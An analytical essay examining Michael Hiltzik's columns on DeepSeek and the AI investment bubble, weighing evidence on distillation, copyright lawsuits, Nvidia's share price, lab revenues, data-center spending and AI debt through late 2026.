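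*Ross* is the closest of these cases to what OpenAI alleges, because a newcomer trained a rival product on an established company's output. But people wrote the headnotes, so Thomson Reuters could sue for copyright infringement. OpenAI probably can't, because its models generated the output. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court also stressed that the case was not about generative AI. Madigan (2026), writing for an alliance of copyright holders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning threatens generative AI companies anyway.

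By November 2026, almost three years after the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the court had still not ruled on fair use. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. The law professor Matthew Sag, who supports OpenAI's side, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that training is highly transformative and that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. He allows that it may matter whether a developer had lawful access to the material. That could become a problem for OpenAI because newly unsealed material in the case concerns paywalls, as Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, considers the training probably fair but objects to ChatGPT fetching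 web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

In September 2026 the American government backed OpenAI in court, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. That month, its security agencies condemned Chinese firms for training on the outputs of American models. The government can defend both positions in law, for much the same reasons as OpenAI can, but the irony Hiltzik pointed out now applies to the government too.

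### What distillation means for the claim of waste

If rivals can learn from a model's answers, they can benefit from a lab's spending on research, failed experiments and chips by paying for queries. Anthropic says distillers acquire capabilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. A lab can make distillation harder, but it can't prevent it entirely while it sells answers to the public. In October 2026, Anthropic said its new safeguards had reduced the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, EconoTimes reported.

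Hiltzik doesn't draw this conclusion, though it would have given him another reason to doubt that the spending would pay off. An advantage in computing power does little to protect a lab if its competitors can learn from its products.

But the accusation Hiltzik enjoys so much also undermines the argument that he does make. If DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models, its low costs don't show that OpenAI could have spent as little, because OpenAI had no such model to learn from and someone had to pay to build the first one. DeepSeek's costs are therefore weaker evidence of American waste the more truth there is in the accusation.

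How much less depends on how much DeepSeek learned this way, which nobody outside the company knows. According to AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily leaves developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. DeepSeek's mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic would have saved computation regardless of what text the model learned from.

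## Whether AI investment was due for a reckoning

Hiltzik distrusted AI investment before he had heard of DeepSeek, and his doubts could be right even if DeepSeek's costs were not really low. He ends the column by calling the January 27 fall in share prices "well overdue" and saying that AI firms had already wasted a great deal of money. He also says that almost nobody had found a use for the technology that justified its cost, that its errors made it unreliable, and that more capital might not solve its technical problems. These claims are separate, and evidence for one may not support the others, since a company can have an excellent product and an overpriced stock.

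### Hiltzik's other columns on the bubble

Hiltzik had drawn conclusions about AI from an earlier fall in Nvidia's shares. In September 2024, after they dropped 9.5% in a day, he published *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* in the Los Angeles Times. He cited Goldman Sachs analysts who expected technology firms to spend over $1 trillion on AI in the coming years, with little to show for it so far. He also cited the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who forecast that AI would add only about 1% to American GDP over ten years.

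In his August 2025 column *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash*, Hiltzik called OpenAI's new model GPT-5 "a bust" and wrote that its release had brought the belief that AI would relentlessly advance past human intelligence to a "screeching halt". In January he had predicted that the DeepSeek shock would "reverberate for a long time", but the August column doesn't mention DeepSeek.

*How the coming AI-related IPOs could puncture the AI bubble*, from June 2026, doesn't mention it either. The article argues that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public because insiders sensed a peak. Hiltzik also writes that he joined those who see a bubble "almost a year ago", after GPT-5, but he had been expressing similar doubts since September 2024, when he said it would be no surprise if the whole boom evaporated.

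Nvidia's share price was a poor guide to whether AI investment was due for a reckoning. By Hiltzik's figures, it was no higher than about $106 after the fall of September 2024, rose to about $142 by the eve of the DeepSeek crash, and dropped to about $118 in the crash. The "overdue" reckoning therefore left Nvidia worth more than it had been after the September fall.

### What a one-day fall can prove

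A share price is roughly what investors will pay for a company's future profits. A sudden fall means they have lowered their estimate of those profits or become more nervous about it. They may be wrong, and may quickly change their minds. Nvidia regained more than 40% of its loss the next day.

The fall is also poor evidence that American firms had wasted money on chips. The $593 billion was lost market value, not money spent. Any wasted money would have come from Microsoft, Alphabet and their investors, and much of it would have gone to Nvidia as revenue. Yet shares in Microsoft and Alphabet fell far less that Monday than shares in the companies that sell chips and power. This suggests that investors expected the industry to buy less in future. They may also have thought that it had already bought too much, but the share prices don't show that.

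In *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubted that DeepSeek had caused the fall. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's chips, so he didn't see why its success was bad news for Nvidia. He found it even harder to explain why Wall Street took a week to react to R1. He suspected that someone had tipped off traders about President Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which Trump announced later that Monday. Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, didn't fall again after the announcement, which Lee took as a sign that prices already reflected the news. He admitted that he couldn't prove this.

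The app's sudden popularity over the weekend partly explains the delay. The point about Nvidia's chips is weaker because, as one of Lee's readers replied, DeepSeek had used a limited number of older Nvidia chips, while investors had valued Nvidia on the assumption that customers would want vast quantities of the newest ones.

The tariff theory does not explain the other share price moves well. AMD, Nvidia's rival, also relies on TSMC to make its chips, but Lee himself reports that it fell only 6%. Vistra, which generates electricity in the United States and has little reason to fear a tariff on Taiwanese chips, fell much further than Nvidia. Its fall makes sense if investors expected fewer data centers. And if traders had sold Nvidia because they knew tariffs were coming, it is hard to understand why the stock rebounded on Tuesday, just after Trump confirmed them.

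So DeepSeek probably did cause most of the fall, as Hiltzik assumed. But many people immediately thought that investors had the economics backwards.

### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

Hiltzik's newspaper published the opposing case about a week after his column. In *What China’s DeepSeek breakthrough really means for the future of AI*, the political scientist Victor Menaldo took up an argument that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had based on the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 19th century that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use. Menaldo's best example is steel. The Bessemer process made steel much cheaper to produce, and consumption grew so much that spending on it eventually rose.

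Whether this happens depends on how much more customers use AI when the price falls. Suppose a new method cuts the computation behind each answer to a tenth. If people then ask for five times as many answers, the industry needs half as many chips as before. If they ask for twenty times as many, it needs twice as many chips.

Lee expected the stronger response. He pointed out that the cost of computing had fallen for 60 years while Intel and Nvidia grew. Reasoning models such as R1 gave him another reason, because they produce better answers when they generate more text first, so cheaper tokens lead to more answers and longer ones.

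Hiltzik concedes that lower costs might make AI more appealing to business customers, but he doesn't connect this with his verdict on the crash. If lower costs brought in enough new customers, the industry would need more of Nvidia's chips, and the fall in Nvidia's shares would have been a mistake rather than a reckoning.

The industry did buy more chips. Nvidia's revenue was $35 billion in the three months through October 2024, the last quarter it reported before the crash. For the same months of 2026, it reported $115.8 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centers. It forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, according to *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang* (Phillips, 2026). Anyone who sold on January 27 because they expected AI developers to need fewer chips was wrong about at least the next two years.

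This doesn't prove that the Jevons paradox was at work. Chip sales would also rise if labs spent their savings on stronger models, as Amodei argues they do, or because of plain overconfidence. The paradox also doesn't guarantee anyone a profit. Cheap steel benefited the people who used it, but a steelmaker could still go bankrupt when the price collapsed.

### Nvidia's shares and the spending on data centers

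According to American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble*, Nvidia's value reached $4.9 trillion in October 2025. That was about 70% more than at the close on January 27. But the shares had fallen 28% before the November 2026 results, the first since Nvidia's founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, according to Wheatley's *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026). Phillips reported that they rose 2.3% in the first hours after the results, then fell. The fall was about 13%, according to the news site AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), which also mentioned a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation into Nvidia's accounting.

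Applying both falls to Nvidia's October 2025 value gives about $3.1 trillion, still slightly more than the company was worth on the evening of the DeepSeek crash. This is a rough estimate, since the first fall may have started from a higher or lower price. The shares fell this far while sales doubled, so investors had evidently expected even more growth or doubted that it would last.

The biggest buyers of chips also ignored the warning of January 2025. American Affairs put the large cloud companies' capital spending needs at $360 billion for 2025, and Goldman Sachs expected more than $500 billion in 2026. That forecast was too low. dwealth.news' *Did the AI Bubble Burst?* mentions projections of about $750 billion for 2026, and cnyes' *大空頭1.5萬字長文引爭論*, a Chinese summary of Zitron's July 2026 essay, gives more than $765 billion for the four largest firms alone. Menaldo cited a projection of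 over $1 trillion by 2029, but at this rate the firms would pass that total by the end of 2026.

None of this refutes Hiltzik's claim of waste, because he thinks the spending is the problem. A company that doubles its budget may have found good uses for the money, or it may be making the same mistake on a larger scale. The amount final customers pay is a better test of which is true than Nvidia's revenue, which is the same spending recorded by the seller.

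### What customers pay and what the labs lose

According to American Affairs, end users paid about $4 billion for language models in 2024, and the companies had yet to explain why those users would soon pay hundreds of billions. Anthropic alone has since taken in more than four times that $4 billion in a single quarter. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

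Anthropic still had an operating loss of $567 million, for which it mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. But that loss is only about 3% of revenue, so its customers paid for nearly everything it spent on running its business that quarter. In the previous quarter it had made an operating profit. Hiltzik was right when he wrote in June that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet reported a profitable quarter, but Anthropic was just finishing one. (Its net loss for the third quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes.)

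These accounts are hard to reconcile with Zitron's claim, in the cnyes summary, that AI companies sell $40 worth of service for $1. They also count against Hiltzik's statement that almost no one had found a use worth the cost, at least as a description of 2026. Customers who spent $17 billion in three months, at prices close to the cost of providing the service, presumably thought it was worth having.

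OpenAI's finances look much worse. Hiltzik reports that it lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion, citing audited figures that Zitron and the *Financial Times* had published. He asked OpenAI whether they were accurate and got no reply. But the headline loss exaggerates how much the business costs to run. The same accounts, as cnyes gives them, show total expenses of $34 billion, about $21 billion more than revenue, so the rest of the loss must have come from other items. OpenAI used up even less cash, $9 billion, though Zitron expected $17 billion for 2026. Its 2025 revenue covered less than 40% of its expenses, and by any of these measures it depends on investors.

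Some of the industry's revenue is also circular. Investors fund a lab, the lab pays a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia. Zitron says that about 70% of the AI industry's revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic's spending on computation. If so, much of the growth in the rest of the industry depends on whether those two companies can keep paying. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, which is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

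### Uses and errors

Hiltzik gave more evidence for his low opinion of AI tools in the September 2024 column than in the one on DeepSeek. The head of a company that used AI to extract executives' promises from earnings calls had found it "60% right, 40% wrong". In a British study of 1,020 mammogram results, human experts found 18 cancers that an AI system missed, and the system found two that the experts missed. Boston Consulting Group found that people who used OpenAI's best model for business problem solving did 23% worse than those who worked without it.

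These were reasonable grounds for caution in 2024, but they don't show that the tools were useless. Hiltzik quotes the consultants' conclusion that it "isn't obvious" when the technology suits a task, but it could still suit some tasks very well.

By 2026 his complaint had changed, and he was writing about companies that used so much AI that they struggled to pay for it. Anthropic and others had moved from flat subscriptions to charging by usage, and Uber's chief technology officer said in April that the company had spent its whole 2026 budget for Claude by mid-March. Hiltzik also cites Uber's chief operating officer, who reported seeing no productivity gains to match the spending, and a survey by the software firm Orgvue in which more than half of the companies admitted that replacing workers with AI had been a mistake.

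Uber's staff were using Claude at nearly five times the planned rate, which suggests the tool had some use. But employees who don't see the bill will use a tool well past the point where it pays for itself, so heavy use doesn't settle whether Uber got its money's worth. Prof G Media cites a figure from *The Economist* that corporate spending on AI as a whole grew 13-fold from 2025 to 2026, but says that this growth had recently hit a "speed bump". Parmy Olson, who had thought in January 2025 that the billions spent on AI were not entirely wasted, wrote in *The AI Bill Is Bigger Than Ever — and Coming Due* (2026) that the debate about returns "stubbornly persists".

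Hiltzik treats errors as a fundamental obstacle to using AI in industry, which is plausible for customer service but much less so for software. Errors matter less when someone can easily catch them. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, and a computer can check a formal proof, so a model that is often wrong may still save a lot of time. A shopper who asks for a recipe has no similar way to check it. One of Hiltzik's examples from 2024 is a New Zealand grocery chain whose recipe bot recommended a potentially lethal drink of bleach and ammonia.

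He was more clearly wrong about the limits of the technology. In 2024 he repeated the view of some experts that the bots were getting dumber with each version. By October 2026, he was writing about disputes over credit for scientific discoveries. In one, a mathematician who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, essentially accused OpenAI of plagiarism over its solution. In the other, a biologist said his team had already found an enzyme that Anthropic said Claude had discovered. Hiltzik cites both disputes as reasons to doubt AI developers' boasts, but the researchers who complained had found a use for the companies' models in their own work.

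His warning that capital alone wouldn't be enough holds up better. Lee, who was much more optimistic, also thought that the trend toward ever-larger models had stalled in 2024. Developers needed a new idea as well as money, and the industry turned to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produced R1. Amodei expected this stage to use more and more computing power, so it also gave developers a new way to spend money.

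### The continuing case for a bubble

The investor Jeremy Grantham defines a bubble as an inflation-adjusted price two standard deviations above its long-term trend. He wrote in *Valuing AI* (2026) that the American stock market had been in a bubble by that definition for a long time. The definition doesn't depend on whether the technology works, so people can believe in AI and still think there is a bubble. Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI have all acknowledged an AI bubble, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025).

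Such measures are poor at predicting when prices will fall. The Shiller ratio compares share prices with average earnings over ten years. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* reports that it passed 40 in November 2025, close to its record of 44 in December 1999. But it had been above 30, supposedly the danger level, since December 2023, and an investor who sold then would have missed most of Nvidia's rise. Zitron's timing has also been poor. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* lists six occasions in two years on which he announced that the bubble was about to burst, and criticizes him for changing his arguments but not his conclusion. Hiltzik is less specific about dates, so his claim is harder to disprove, but calling a reckoning "overdue" is also a claim about timing.

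The strongest new evidence for Hiltzik's side is the industry's borrowing. In January 2025 the losses fell on shareholders, and a fall in share prices doesn't by itself stop a profitable company from building data centers. Since then the industry has borrowed much more. Morgan Stanley estimated that large technology companies would spend about $3 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2028 and that their own cash would cover only half, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The analyst Gil Luria compared this with the 1990s, when telecommunications companies borrowed money to lay fiber-optic cables for customers they didn't yet have. He warned that if demand for AI merely grew steadily, there would soon be too many data centers and the debt would be worthless.

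Lenders had begun to worry by the fall of 2026. Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026) reports that data-center bond prices had dropped sharply and that bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had reached distressed levels. Trading in credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's failure to repay, more than quadrupled for major AI firms between July and September. Jacobin is a socialist magazine critical of the industry, but bond prices don't depend on its politics. The swaps are weaker evidence of worry than the bond prices, because a bank that has lent more will want more insurance even if it thinks each loan is as safe as before.

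Jacobin also cites a Brookings paper on the revenue the building program would need. By 2032, Americans would have to spend about $3.5 trillion a year on AI, almost 9% of GDP and roughly what they spend on food. That is about 50 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown 12-fold in a year, so the target isn't absurd on its face, but its quarterly growth had already slowed from about 144% to 47%.

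There was little sign of Luria's empty data centers in late 2026, since Anthropic was paying heavily for computing power at short notice. Hiltzik cites a Bloomberg report that nearly half of the American data centers planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, which he takes as a sign of trouble. That is a problem for anyone who has borrowed to build one, but delays also make a glut less likely for now.

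Hiltzik expects the AI labs' stock market listings to puncture the bubble. *Updating our AI bubble call*, from the economics newsletter econjared, explains how this could happen some time after a successful listing. Employees and early investors usually can't sell their shares for the first six months. One study linked the dot-com crash to the end of such restrictions, which brought a great many shares onto the market. A listing also lets pessimists bet against a company's shares, which is difficult while the company is private.
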